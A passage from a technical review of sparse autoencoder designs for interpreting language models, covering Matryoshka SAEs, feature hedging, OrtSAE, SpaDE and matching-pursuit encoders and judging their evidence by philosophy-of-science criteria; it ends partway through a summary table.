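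Bussmann and colleagues first tested Matryoshka SAEs on artificial data with a tree of features, where each feature could occur only if its parent did. With as many latents as features, an ordinary SAE showed absorption, as in earlier toy models, while a Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. This was an easy test, since an SAE that used one direction for both encoding and decoding had passed a similar one and then seemed to fail on Gemma 2 2B. The Matryoshka SAE also had an advantage, because its training adjusted the sparsity penalty to reach the data's true L0 of about 1.23, and nobody knows the true L0 for a language model.

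The second experiment used a four-layer model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity also had latents for the two names, but its general latent still fired on both. The team picked this example by hand, but it is useful because nearly all other evidence on absorption in language models concerns spelling.

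For the main comparison, the team trained Matryoshka SAEs with BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using 500 million tokens, and scored them against six older designs with the SAEBench measures. At an L0 of 40 the results were:

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed for each first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

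The team measured composition by training a second, smaller SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the first. If the meta-SAE can rebuild those directions from a few shared parts, the original latents are probably composites. In a separate comparison at 36,864 latents, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the BatchTopK directions and 42% in the Matryoshka directions. The Matryoshka latents were therefore less composite, but they still shared a good deal of structure.

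The Matryoshka design slightly worsens reconstruction because an ordinary SAE gains some of its accuracy by splitting and absorbing general latents. Training with five levels also took about 50% longer.

### Results the loss did not target

The team designed Matryoshka SAEs to reduce absorption, splitting and composition, so these scores show that the repair works but don't test the reasoning behind it. Three other tasks test that reasoning better. In sparse probing with a single latent for each of 35 concepts, Matryoshka SAEs outperformed BatchTopK at every L0 and all the older designs at low L0.

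The other two tasks test whether researchers can remove one concept without disturbing others. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which a person's gender always matches their profession. Researchers set the latents that carry the unwanted signal to zero and check whether the classifier then identifies the profession correctly. Targeted probe perturbation removes the latents for one class and checks whether only the classifier for that class gets worse. Matryoshka SAEs clearly beat all six older designs on both tasks.

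One would expect these gains if the diagnosis is right, since a latent with gaps makes a poor classifier, and removing it leaves part of the concept behind in other latents. However, the team also chose fixed level sizes over randomly sampled ones because they scored slightly better on SAEBench. By Worrall's rule, the part of the gain that comes from this choice doesn't count as new evidence for the diagnosis. That part is small, since the random version scored almost as well, so it can explain only a little of the difference from the older designs.

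At higher L0, Matryoshka SAEs explained less variance than other designs, but their reconstructions damaged the language model's predictions no more. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that Matryoshka latents capture more of what the language model uses. Alternatively, much of the extra variance the other SAEs explain may have little effect on predictions, whichever latents carry it.

The team also trained SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. On almost every measure, the Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as they grew, while other designs often got worse. This is useful in practice because researchers can train one large SAE instead of several of different sizes. It is less valuable as evidence, since the paper presents the decline of larger SAEs as one of the problems it aims to solve.

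It is less certain that the early latents are the general ones. The team found that they fire more often than later ones, but a latent can fire often and still be specific, as one for the word "the" would. The loss also favors early latents that reduce the error on many inputs, and these could include dense latents with no clear meaning.

On the chess model that Karvonen and colleagues used, Matryoshka SAEs were no better than older designs at an L0 up to 150 and somewhat worse above it. Matryoshka SAEs later scored low on synthetic data too. Bussmann and colleagues point out that the chess model's activations have only 512 dimensions, so an L0 above 150 is a large fraction of its capacity. This could explain why Matryoshka SAEs did worse at high L0, but not why they did no better at low L0. Perhaps properties such as "there is a knight on f3" form few hierarchies, which would leave the design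 little to repair. Researchers could check this by measuring absorption between board properties where one implies the other, such as "there is a knight on f3" and "there is a piece on f3".

### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, May 2025) describes a defect that appears when an SAE has fewer latents than there are features. The SAE puts part of a feature that has no latent into the latent of a correlated feature, much as it mixes features when L0 is too low. Researchers suspect that even very wide SAEs miss features, and most features are probably correlated with some others, so hedging should be common.

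The smallest example has two perpendicular features of strength 1 and an SAE with a single latent. Feature $f_1$ is present on 25% of inputs, and $f_2$ is present on a fifth of those and never without $f_1$. One might expect the latent to point along $f_1$. Without a bias or a sparsity penalty, the direction with the lowest error is instead $f_1 + 0.24 f_2$, scaled to length one:

| Input | Share of inputs | Error with latent along $f_1$ | Error with mixed latent |
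|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | 0 | 0 |
| $f_1$ alone | 20% | 0 | 0.05 |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 5% | 1 | 0.55 |
| Average | | 0.050 | 0.038 |

The mixed latent is slightly wrong on inputs with $f_1$ alone, but it does much better on inputs with both features. In the trained SAE, the latent contained about a quarter as much of $f_2$ as of $f_1$, which agrees with this calculation. A stronger L1 penalty did not help, because $f_2$ occurs only when the latent is already active.

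Chanin and colleagues varied how the features were related. When $f_2$ was less common in the presence of $f_1$, the latent contained a negative amount of $f_2$, as it does when L0 is too low, and a stronger penalty made no difference. When $f_2$ was more common with $f_1$ but could also occur alone, a weak penalty allowed hedging and a strong one prevented it. When the features were independent, the latent was correct and only the decoder's bias took on some of $f_2$. An SAE with two latents learned the merely correlated features correctly, so the shortage of latents caused the hedging.

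Hedging therefore differs from absorption in several ways that researchers can observe:

| | Feature absorption | Feature hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reward for sparsity | Reconstruction error |
| Relation between features | One occurs only with the other | Any correlation |
| Latents available | One for each feature | Too few |
| Effect on the general latent | Its encoder changes but its decoder does not | Both change in the same way |
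| Effect of a wider dictionary | More absorption | Less hedging |

The team used the difference in the decoder to look for hedging in SAEs for language models. They took a trained SAE, added 64 latents, and trained both versions on the same 250 million tokens. If an old latent had mixed in a feature that a new latent now represents, its decoder direction should lose that feature's component. They measured how far the old directions had moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along 64 random directions. On Gemma 2 2B, the resulting hedging degree was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It decreased with width but was still above zero at 65,536 latents.

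In one example of what the measure detects, the team added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents, and the new latent fired on code that loads style sheets into web pages. The old latent that lost the most of the new latent's direction fired on `rel`, an HTML attribute used mainly for linking style sheets. It had apparently carried part of the more specific feature before that feature had its own latent.

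The measure may also count some ordinary feature splitting. If one latent covers both "l" and "L" and a new latent takes over the capitals, the old latent's direction will also move away from the new latent's. But splitting becomes more common in wider SAEs, so it would not obviously explain why the measure falls with width.

### Reweighting the levels

The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE must reconstruct the input with few latents, so each acts as a narrow SAE. The innermost level in Bussmann's SAEs had 2,048 latents, well within the range where hedging was worst. Giving the inner levels their own reconstruction loss prevents absorption, but it also trains the general latents to mix in the specific features that these levels leave out.

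Chanin and colleagues noticed that the two defects push a general latent's encoder in opposite directions. Absorption subtracts the specific features from it, and hedging adds them. They therefore gave the error of each level its own weight $\beta_m$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \beta_m \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

This is the Matryoshka SAE if every weight is 1, and an ordinary SAE if only the outermost level has a weight above zero. The researchers tested the idea on a general feature with three specific ones, each present on 15% of the inputs that contained the general feature. With an inner level of one latent and a weight of 0.25, hedging and absorption almost cancelled out. When the specific features had frequencies of 2%, 20% and 50%, no single weight suited all three. At the best compromise, about 0.17, the general latent still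 hedged slightly on the most common feature and absorbed slightly on the rarest. Training started from the correct solution, so these experiments tested whether an SAE stays there but not whether it would find it.

They then trained Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 latents and five levels on Gemma 2 2B, multiplying the weight by a constant factor at each step inwards. A factor of 0.75 gives weights of 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1, from the innermost level to the outermost. Over ten training runs for each setting, SAEs with this factor scored better than both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation, and absorption stayed low. Scores on spurious correlation removal improved as the inner levels got more weight. The researchers could not explain this, since the metric should measure much the same thing as targeted probe perturbation.

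Bussmann and colleagues had already tried weighting each level in proportion to the number of latents it adds. This made the language model's predictions as accurate as with BatchTopK but worsened absorption and spurious correlation removal, so they kept equal weights. With their five levels, that rule would give the innermost level only about 6% of the outermost level's weight, far less than the 32% above, so they may have reduced the innermost weight too much. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes another design with a narrow top level, which also gets a low weight, 0.1, because it has less capacity than the whole SAE.

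Hedging also explains a result that Bussmann's team had left unexplained. When they stopped the outer levels from influencing how the inner latents learned, absorption fell at low L0, but sparse probing and loss recovered got worse. In the toy model, the same change has the effect of giving the inner level infinite weight, and the general latent hedges strongly.

Feature hedging is therefore a new phenomenon, not just another name for the errors in Matryoshka SAEs. It occurs in SAEs without nested levels, and it changes with SAE width in the opposite direction from absorption. The hedging explanation also implied that adding latents would change the decoder directions of existing latents, which experiments then showed.

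The reweighting is closer to a second patch. It balances one distortion against another, and the toy model with unequal frequencies shows that one weight per level can't remove both. The scores support it only moderately, because the researchers chose the factor of 0.75 using the same measures that show its advantage. If they picked the best value in the sweep, it could hardly have scored worse than both extremes. Still, the same value did well on three measures over ten runs, which is some evidence for the reweighting. Choosing the factor on one language model and testing it unchanged on another would give stronger evidence.

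### Keeping decoder directions apart

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, reduce absorption without nested levels. They start from the observation that an absorbed latent points partly in the general latent's direction. In the example of "short", the separate directions $p$ and $c$ have a cosine similarity of 0, while $p$ and $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ have one of 0.71. Their design adds a penalty to a BatchTopK SAE that compares each latent with its most similar neighbour:

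$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(\max_{j \neq i} \cos(d_i, d_j)\Big)^2$$

Here $n$ is the number of latents. Comparing all pairs would be too slow, so each training step divides the latents at random into groups of 8,192 and compares only latents in the same group. An SAE with 65,536 latents has eight groups, so two similar latents land in the same group in about one step out of eight. Computing the penalty only every fifth step, with five times the weight, gave nearly the same results with about a fifth of the extra computation.

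The team compared the designs at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Llama 3 8B, all with an L0 of 70:

| Model | Design | Explained variance | Absorption rate | Spurious correlation removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.220 | 0.308 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.015 | 0.385 |
| | OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.095 | 0.322 |
| Llama 3 8B | BatchTopK | 0.769 | 0.148 | 0.103 |
| | Matryoshka | 0.722 | 0.022 | 0.191 |
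| | OrtSAE | 0.762 | 0.070 | 0.151 |

OrtSAE roughly halved absorption and kept most of BatchTopK's accuracy. Matryoshka SAEs absorbed far less and did best at removing spurious correlations, but lost three to five points of explained variance. This is useful evidence for Matryoshka SAEs because it comes from a paper proposing a rival method and shows that the gains extend to another layer and another language model.

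Some of the evidence for OrtSAE is circular. Its latents have lower cosine similarity to one another than those of other designs, but its training penalises high cosine similarity. *Tree SAE* (2026), like Bussmann's paper, measures composition by the average cosine similarity between each latent and its nearest neighbour, so OrtSAE would do well on this measure almost by construction. Korznikov and colleagues also report that 9% of OrtSAE's latents are distinct from every BatchTopK latent, while 1.5% of BatchTopK's latents are distinct from every OrtSAE latent. They count a latent as distinct if its cosine similarity with every latent of the other SAE is below 0.2. In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B's activations, a random direction would usually pass this test, so the 9% figure does not show that the additional latents represent real features.

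The penalty also assumes that features point in nearly perpendicular directions. If the language model itself represents "cat" and "dog" in similar directions, an SAE that forces them apart describes the model less accurately. For this reason, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) proposes that only features at different levels of a hierarchy should be perpendicular, while features at the same level may interfere. *C²R* (2026) argues that OrtSAE's uniform penalty can destroy rare features early in training, and instead regularises the latents' activations. Combining the two methods improved the results further, so C²R corrects some problems that the penalty on decoder directions does not.

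Korznikov and colleagues say that OrtSAE avoids the hedging of Matryoshka SAEs. OrtSAE has no narrow levels, so it should at least avoid the additional hedging they cause. But its dictionary is still finite, so it may still hedge, and the team's four measures of whether latents are separate concepts do not test for this.

### Reusing a distilled core

*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* addresses another problem, that Matryoshka SAEs can learn different latents each time researchers train them. The method looks for a small core of latents that remain useful when training starts again:

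1. It trains a Matryoshka SAE and scores the latents in the smallest reconstruction. A latent scores highly if it is often strongly active along a direction to which the language model's next-token loss is sensitive.
2. It keeps the smallest set of latents that accounts for 90% of the total score.
3. It starts a new SAE with the encoder directions of these latents copied and frozen. Everything else, including their decoder directions, starts afresh.

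After seven cycles on Gemma 2 2B, the researchers kept only the 197 latents that appeared in the core in each of the last two cycles. They then trained new SAEs at several values of L0 with these encoder directions frozen. As a control, they trained one SAE with a core of random directions. During training, the control SAE almost stopped using its random core, while the others continued to use the distilled one. This is a weak test, because nearly any learned direction should be more useful than a random one. A comparison with 197 core latents from a single training run would have shown whether the seven cycles were worth running.

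The new SAEs did better than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether researchers can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing others. The new SAEs' automated interpretability scores dropped sharply at the lowest values of L0. In the main version, the core latents do not count towards the sparsity limit, so these SAEs have more active latents than their nominal setting. A version with the usual limit showed similar trends.

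The experiment also bears on whether the early latents are stable general features. Latents rarely survived from one cycle to the next when $k$ was between 20 and 80, and survived much more often at 160 and 320. If there were a fixed set of general features for the innermost level to learn, one would hope that survival depended less on a training setting like $k$. However, the selection favours latents that strongly affect predictions, so a general feature with little effect on the next token could drop out even if it appeared in every run.

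### Adoption in public SAE collections

The first Gemma Scope collection, from 2024, used JumpReLU without nested levels. Google DeepMind adopted Matryoshka training in *Gemma Scope 2*, announced on 19 December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, along with skip-transcoders, related networks that imitate a layer's computation. The SAEs combine a Matryoshka loss, meant to reduce absorption, with the L0 penalty that aims at a target value and a penalty on high-frequency latents. According to Google DeepMind's public *Gemma Scope* page, Matryoshka training helps SAEs "detect more useful concepts and resolve flaws".

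This is evidence that experienced SAE users consider the benefits worth the extra training time. It does not show which component is responsible for the collection's quality, because the SAEs differ from the earlier ones in several ways. Widths of up to a million latents also make the scaling result more important.

### How the repairs answer the four questions

| Question | Matryoshka SAE | Reweighted levels | OrtSAE |
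|---|---|---|---|
| Which anomaly was known? | Absorption, splitting, composition, worse results in larger SAEs | Hedging in narrow levels | Absorption, composition, cost of Matryoshka training |
| What was the diagnosis? | A reward for sparsity in a dictionary without levels favours specific latents | Reconstruction error rewards mixing when latents are scarce | Absorbed and composite latents overlap with others |
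| What else followed? | Better probing and cleaner removal of concepts | One weight should not suit specific features of different frequencies | Better removal of concepts |
| What did tests show? | Confirmed on language models, no gain on chess | Confirmed in a toy model | Confirmed, but with a smaller gain than Matryoshka |

The Matryoshka SAE has a better claim to be progressive in Lakatos's sense than the other repairs for absorption. It explains several known defects with one hypothesis, which also implies that a single latent should detect a concept better and that researchers should be able to remove the concept by switching off fewer latents. Carrier would count these as further facts. Zahar's rule is stricter about absorption and width but still allows the results on concept removal, to the extent that they did not guide the choice of version. The repair was never ad hoc in Smid's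 sense. It also belongs to the programme's positive heuristic, because it adds an assumption about how features relate and changes the loss to match.

The Matryoshka SAE does not fully meet Lakatos's requirement that a new theory keep what its predecessor got right. Reconstruction is a little worse, and general latents may now contain parts of specific features that an ordinary SAE of the same width would keep separate. Hedging also makes the absorption score less informative, because a latent that mixes in parts of several specific features will fire on their inputs and have no gaps. A general latent can therefore be less pure than before even when the absorption rate is 0.05. Reporting absorption with hedging degree at each level would show how much of the improvement remains.

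## Architectures derived from a theory of representations

Bussmann and colleagues built hierarchy into the Matryoshka SAE because absorption had already shown that ordinary SAEs handle it badly. Other researchers in 2025 instead started from an assumption about how models represent concepts, or from the mathematics of SAE training, and then worked out where existing designs should fail. This is close to what Lakatos meant by a positive heuristic. It should also produce better evidence by Zahar's rule, since nobody can fit a prediction to a result that does not exist yet.

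### The shapes an encoder can pick out

An encoder computes a score for each latent and then turns the scores into activations. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the second step as a projection, which replaces a list of scores with the nearest list in some permitted set. For ReLU, the permitted lists are those without negative numbers. For TopK, they must also have at most $k$ nonzero entries. Scores of 3, 1 and −2 become 3, 1 and 0 under ReLU, and 3, 0 and 0 under TopK with $k = 1$. JumpReLU combines the ReLU projection with a projection onto lists of zeros and ones, which produces the jump.

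The projection determines each latent's receptive field, the region of activation space in which the latent fires. A latent can stand for a single concept only if its receptive field covers that concept's activations and no others. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent fires wherever one dot product exceeds a threshold, so its receptive field is everything on one side of a flat boundary. Leaving biases aside, doubling an activation vector doubles every score and keeps their order, so a TopK latent's receptive field is a set of pyramids with their tips at the origin. From these shapes Hindupur and colleagues derived what each encoder should find and miss:

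| Encoder | Concepts it should isolate | Concepts it should miss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | Those that a flat boundary separates from all others | Those that need a curved boundary |
| TopK | Those that differ in direction and occupy equally many dimensions | Those that occupy more dimensions than $k$ |

Earlier findings suggested that real models would contain both kinds of difficult concept. Researchers had found circular representations of days and months, as well as concepts that a network distinguishes by the size of the activation instead of its direction.

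### Tests on clusters, and the SpaDE encoder

To test the first prediction, the team drew points in two dimensions from several clusters, each standing for a concept. A straight line could separate the clusters far from the origin, but not those near it. The team scored latents by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a latent activates on most of a concept's points and few others. ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on an outer cluster and never exceeded 0.5 on an inner one. This result mainly checks the derivation, because training cannot bend these latents' flat boundaries. The TopK result was less certain in advance. Hindupur and colleagues had expected TopK's more flexible receptive fields to handle inner clusters to some extent, but it did somewhat poorly on both kinds.

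The second test used five clusters that occupied 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of a 128-dimensional space. TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when $k$ exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other designs used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. Researchers already knew that a fixed $k$ was a weakness, but the link between the required $k$ and the number of dimensions was new.

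Hindupur and colleagues then designed an encoder for both kinds of concept, the Sparsemax Distance Encoder, or SpaDE. Each latent has a prototype $w_i$, a point in activation space, and its score depends on the distance from the input to that point:

$$z = \mathrm{Sparsemax}(-\lambda\, d), \qquad d_i = \lVert x - w_i \rVert_2^2$$

Sparsemax projects the scores onto lists of non-negative numbers that add up to one. It does this by subtracting the same amount from every score and setting negative results to zero. Suppose an input has squared distances of 0.2, 0.5 and 3 to three prototypes. With $\lambda = 1$ the activations are 0.65, 0.35 and 0. With $\lambda = 10$ they are 1, 0 and 0. The scaling factor $\lambda$ controls sparsity, but the number of active latents still depends on how many prototypes lie near the input. The training loss also penalises each active latent in proportion to its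 distance, which pulls the prototypes towards the data.

SpaDE reached an F1 of 1 on the inner and outer clusters, and with suitable settings the number of active latents almost exactly matched the dimension of each cluster. The team also trained SAEs on small transformers that had learned an artificial grammar, and on DINOv2, a vision model, using photographs from ten classes. SpaDE's best latents identified parts of speech perfectly on the grammar. On the photographs, these latents scored highest in every class, with an F1 of 1 for a few classes, including tench and gas pumps.

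All these data sets suit SpaDE because each input belongs to exactly one concept. A word in the grammar has one part of speech, and a photograph has one class. SAEs for language models must find dozens of features on the same token, and Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that latents may behave differently when concepts overlap. SpaDE's activations always add up to one, so they measure how close an input is to one prototype compared with the others. They do not measure how strong a feature is, which the repairs for shrinkage tried to measure accurately.

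The vision experiment has another weakness as a test of the theory. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs scored better on some classes than on others, and the team took this as a sign that some classes are harder to separate with a flat boundary. A real test would be to measure how linearly separable each class is without using the SAEs, for example with a linear classifier for each class, and then check whether this predicts the SAEs' scores.

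### Choosing latents one at a time

*From Flat to Hierarchical* starts from the assumption that only features at different levels of a hierarchy are perpendicular, which it calls conditional orthogonality. The assumption comes from an earlier analysis of hierarchical concepts by Kiho Park and colleagues.

Similar directions within a level cause trouble for an encoder that scores all latents at once. Suppose "dog" has the direction $(1, 0)$ and "cat" the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, and an input contains only "cat" with strength 2, so the activation is $(1.6, 1.2)$. If the encoder uses these same directions as detectors, "cat" scores 2 and "dog" scores 1.6, although no dog is present. The researchers avoid this with matching pursuit, a signal-processing algorithm from 1993 that they turned into an encoder:

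1. Take the dot product of the activation with every latent's decoder direction, and select the latent with the highest result.
2. Subtract that latent's contribution from the activation.
3. Repeat with the remainder.

In the example, the encoder selects "cat" and subtracts the whole activation, so nothing remains for "dog" to detect. If $r$ is the current remainder and $d_j$ the selected direction, which has length one, a step gives

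$$r' = r - (d_j \cdot r)\,d_j, \qquad \lVert r' \rVert_2^2 = \lVert r \rVert_2^2 - (d_j \cdot r)^2.$$

The new remainder is perpendicular to the direction just selected, so the next latent explains something different. This favours combinations of features from different levels. The second equation shows that an extra step can never increase the error. A researcher can therefore allow more active latents after training without raising the error, whereas doing this with TopK SAEs raised their error on DINOv2.

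The main evidence on hierarchy comes from artificial data with 20 concepts: 11 general ones and nine specific ones that could occur only with their parent. When the concepts were perpendicular, ReLU and BatchTopK SAEs showed absorption. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided it, but gave siblings (specific concepts under the same parent) directions that pointed partly away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered every direction and activation exactly, both in this case and when concepts at the same level had a similarity of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered only part of the structure, and at 0.9 it kept the hierarchy but used one latent per parent instead of three.

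The prediction was specific and it came true, but the comparison favoured matching pursuit in three ways:

- The 20 concepts lay in 20 dimensions, so the data contained no superposition.
- The matching-pursuit SAE used the same directions for encoding and decoding, a change that had already been enough to remove absorption in toy models.
- The other designs had to reach an L0 of 1.36, while matching pursuit continued until almost nothing remained or the set of active latents stopped changing.

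The third difference matters because matching pursuit alone still rewards absorption. A latent that combines "starts with S" and "short" takes one step, while separate latents take two.

The researchers also trained SAEs on four vision models, including DINOv2 and CLIP, which represents images and captions in the same space. The matching-pursuit SAEs explained more variance than the other designs at the same sparsity. On CLIP, most latents of ordinary SAEs responded either to images or to captions, while many matching-pursuit latents responded to both. The researchers interpret these latents as concepts shared by images and captions. But the score used to measure this compares a latent's average activation over all images with its average over all captions, so it does not show that the latent fires on an image and a caption with the same content.

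A larger synthetic test, *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), led to the opposite conclusion about matching pursuit. It compared SAE designs on data with thousands of known features, all in superposition and many in hierarchies. Matching-pursuit SAEs explained the most variance, but their latents matched the true features poorly, both in direction and in when they fired. To find the cause, the researchers varied the number of dimensions, since fewer dimensions force the features to overlap more. As the overlap grew, the other designs explained less variance, while matching-pursuit SAEs explained more but matched the true features less well.

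Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the more flexible encoder improves its reconstruction by using chance overlaps between features. This weakens the evidence from the vision models, because an SAE that fits overlaps would also explain more variance in those models. They also cite Chanin's 2025 experiments on language models, in which matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed activations well but scored poorly on SAEBench.

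Their data test only part of the original idea. The researchers adopted matching pursuit for the case where siblings are similar, but they drew feature directions almost at random, so siblings in the data are no more alike than unrelated features. This missing similarity cannot explain the failure, because the design had also recovered the 20 concepts when siblings were perpendicular. Superposition, the small dictionary and the fixed number of steps are more likely causes, and all three are normal for an SAE on a language model.

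### Traps in the training objective

In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) keep the linear representation hypothesis and look for the fault in the training objective. They call resampling and the auxiliary loss for dead latents "ad-hoc engineering solutions", meaning that these remedies lack a justification. Their theory is meant to supply one for SAEs and related networks such as transcoders.

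They first simplify the loss by considering each feature on its own. For an SAE, the simplified loss is

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \sum_i M_i\, \big\lVert f_i - W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}} f_i) \big\rVert_2^2,$$

where $f_i$ is a feature's direction, $\sigma$ is the activation rule, and $M_i$ grows with how often the feature occurs alone and how strong it is. Now fix which features activate which latents. With the encoder held still, the loss has a simple bowl shape as the decoder varies, and the reverse is also true. Mathematicians call such a function biconvex. It can have partial minima, which are points where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone brings no improvement, even though a much better solution exists elsewhere.

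The smallest example from Tang and colleagues has two perpendicular features, two latents and a TopK rule with $k = 1$. The first latent is polysemantic. It fires with strength 1 on both features, and its decoder column is $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$. The second latent is dead. Each feature has a squared error of ½, so the loss is 1, while the correct solution has a loss of 0. The decoder column is already the average of the two features, which minimizes the error for this encoder, and no other encoder row works better with that column. Tang and colleagues prove that a partial minimum with positive loss exists for every way of dividing the features among latents that an encoder can produce, as long as some latent responds to several features.

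Training can escape a partial minimum because it changes the encoder and decoder together. In the example, one can gradually rotate the first latent towards the first feature without raising the loss. The second feature then has no latent, and only the dead latent could represent it. So this explanation, like earlier accounts, relies heavily on dead latents receiving no gradient.

Tang and colleagues' explanation of absorption is weaker. They treat a general concept such as "dog" as a group of specific ones, such as breeds. They prove that if an encoder can produce a latent that fires on every breed, it can also produce one that misses a breed which has its own latent. This shows that absorption is possible, but not that training prefers it. By their definition, the "dog" latent that fires on every breed is also polysemantic, so the theorem about partial minima applies equally to the wanted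 solution and the absorbed one. Chanin and colleagues' explanation is better here because it shows that absorption uses one fewer active latent and therefore lowers the loss.

The simplified loss is also limited because the theorem that justifies it requires each of the $n$ features to occur on at most one input in $n$, so an input contains at most one feature on average. Even at that frequency, the theorem's bound on the approximation error is as large as the greatest possible reconstruction error, so the bound is useful only for much rarer features. SAEs for language models commonly have an L0 of dozens or more.

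The theory brings polysemantic latents, dead latents and absorption into one mathematical description, but it gets little credit for explaining these known defects by Carrier's criterion. Carrier counts only regular relations between measurable quantities as facts, and the theory mostly shows that bad solutions exist. It does not imply how the share of dead latents should change with the size of the SAE, or how absorption should change with L0, although researchers have measured both. Absorption also requires the extra assumption that features form groups, which is a second hypothesis by Carrier's definition.

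Tang and colleagues tested one implication of the theory on a language model. If dead latents are associated with bad partial minima, resampling them should lower the loss. They trained an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3.1 8B, and resampling did give a lower final loss. This is weak support for the theory, because Bricken and colleagues had used resampling since 2023 for much the same reason, and the simpler explanation that dead latents receive no gradient implies the same result.

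### Anchoring some latents to known directions

The new remedy comes from another part of the theory. When an SAE has more latents than there are features, many different solutions reach a simplified loss of zero, and some of them recover no true feature. Feature anchoring narrows the choice by adding a penalty that holds the first $m$ latents close to known directions $a_i$:

$$\lambda_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(\lVert e_i - a_i \rVert_2^2 + \lVert d_i - a_i \rVert_2^2\big)$$

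Here $e_i$ is the latent's encoder row and $d_i$ is its decoder column. The method needs some features supplied in advance. If the diagnosis is right, anchoring a few latents should also help the other latents learn their features. This prediction goes beyond the defects that the theory was proposed to explain.

Tang and colleagues tested anchoring on synthetic data with 1,000 features and measured recovery only for features they had not used as anchors. Anchoring raised the share recovered from 84.9% to 87.6% for TopK SAEs and from 84.8% to 89.4% for BatchTopK SAEs. The prediction held, but the gains were modest. Each input contained about ten features on average, more than the theorem allows, so the method helps somewhat even outside the conditions the theory covers.

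The gains were much larger on CLIP representations of ImageNet photographs, where the researchers used the average representation of each class in place of true features. With 30 anchors, recovery rose from zero to 24% for TopK. The anchors alone cannot account for this, since 24% of the 1,000 classes is 240. But the measure lets one latent count as the best match for several classes, and the averages of related classes may lie close together. Requiring a separate latent for each class would show how much of the gain remains without this overlap.

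The concern about narrow SAEs also remains unresolved for anchoring, because the synthetic experiment used 16,000 latents for 1,000 features. SAEs for language models probably have fewer latents than features, which is the condition under which feature hedging arises.

### Shrinkage without a penalty

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, study an SAE with no L1 penalty and still find shrinkage. They assume that overlapping features point in opposite directions or form regular polygons, as in earlier toy models of superposition. Under this assumption, the best SAE learns the true directions, but its activations can be wrong.

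Suppose feature A has a dimension to itself, while B and C point in opposite directions along a second one. If A has strength 0.5, B has 1.0 and C has 0.8, the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$, because B and C nearly cancel. The SAE outputs 0.5 for A, 0.2 for B and 0 for C. Gao and colleagues' test for shrinkage would not detect the errors in B and C, since no correction would improve a reconstruction that is already perfect.

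The SAE may not be at fault here. The activation would be the same if B had strength 0.2 and C were absent, so no method that uses only the activation could tell the two cases apart, and changing the SAE's loss would not help.

The derivation implies that recovery should improve as features become rarer, because features that almost never occur together cannot cancel. Cui and colleagues confirmed this on synthetic data, using SAEs with 200 latents trained on 20-dimensional activations. As features became rarer, each latent responded to fewer of them.

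Their remedy multiplies the error in each dimension of the activation by a weight $\gamma_i$ before squaring it:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_i \gamma_i^2\,(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2$$

The theory recommends smaller weights for dimensions that many features share. Researchers cannot observe this sharing directly, so the team used variance as a proxy and gave more weight to dimensions with higher variance. On synthetic data with common features, the weighted SAE recovered the true feature strengths more accurately than an unweighted one and reconstructed activations about as well. When features were rare, there was little left to improve, as the theory implies.

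On Pythia-160M, the strongest weighting in the team's main comparison raised automated interpretability scores in all 12 layers, by 3.8 points on average. A milder weighting helped less and slightly lowered the score in two layers. These gains fit the theory but don't show that its explanation is right. Features in language models don't generally line up with single dimensions, so it is unclear which dimensions should count as less shared. In a test on a vision model, the team weighted each dimension based on how consistently its strongest inputs belonged to one class, then judged the latents by the same kind of score.

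### Did starting from theory help?

The four questions give these answers:

| Design | Known anomaly | Diagnosis | What else followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaDE | Circular and multi-dimensional concepts, a fixed $k$ | Receptive fields do not fit the shapes of concepts | ReLU should miss some clusters, and TopK should need a $k$ above a cluster's dimensions | Held on artificial clusters, while TopK did worse than expected on another |
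| Matching-pursuit SAE | Absorption, features that linear encoders miss | Scoring all latents at once confuses similar directions | Recovery of both hierarchy and similar siblings | Held without superposition, poor recovery with it |
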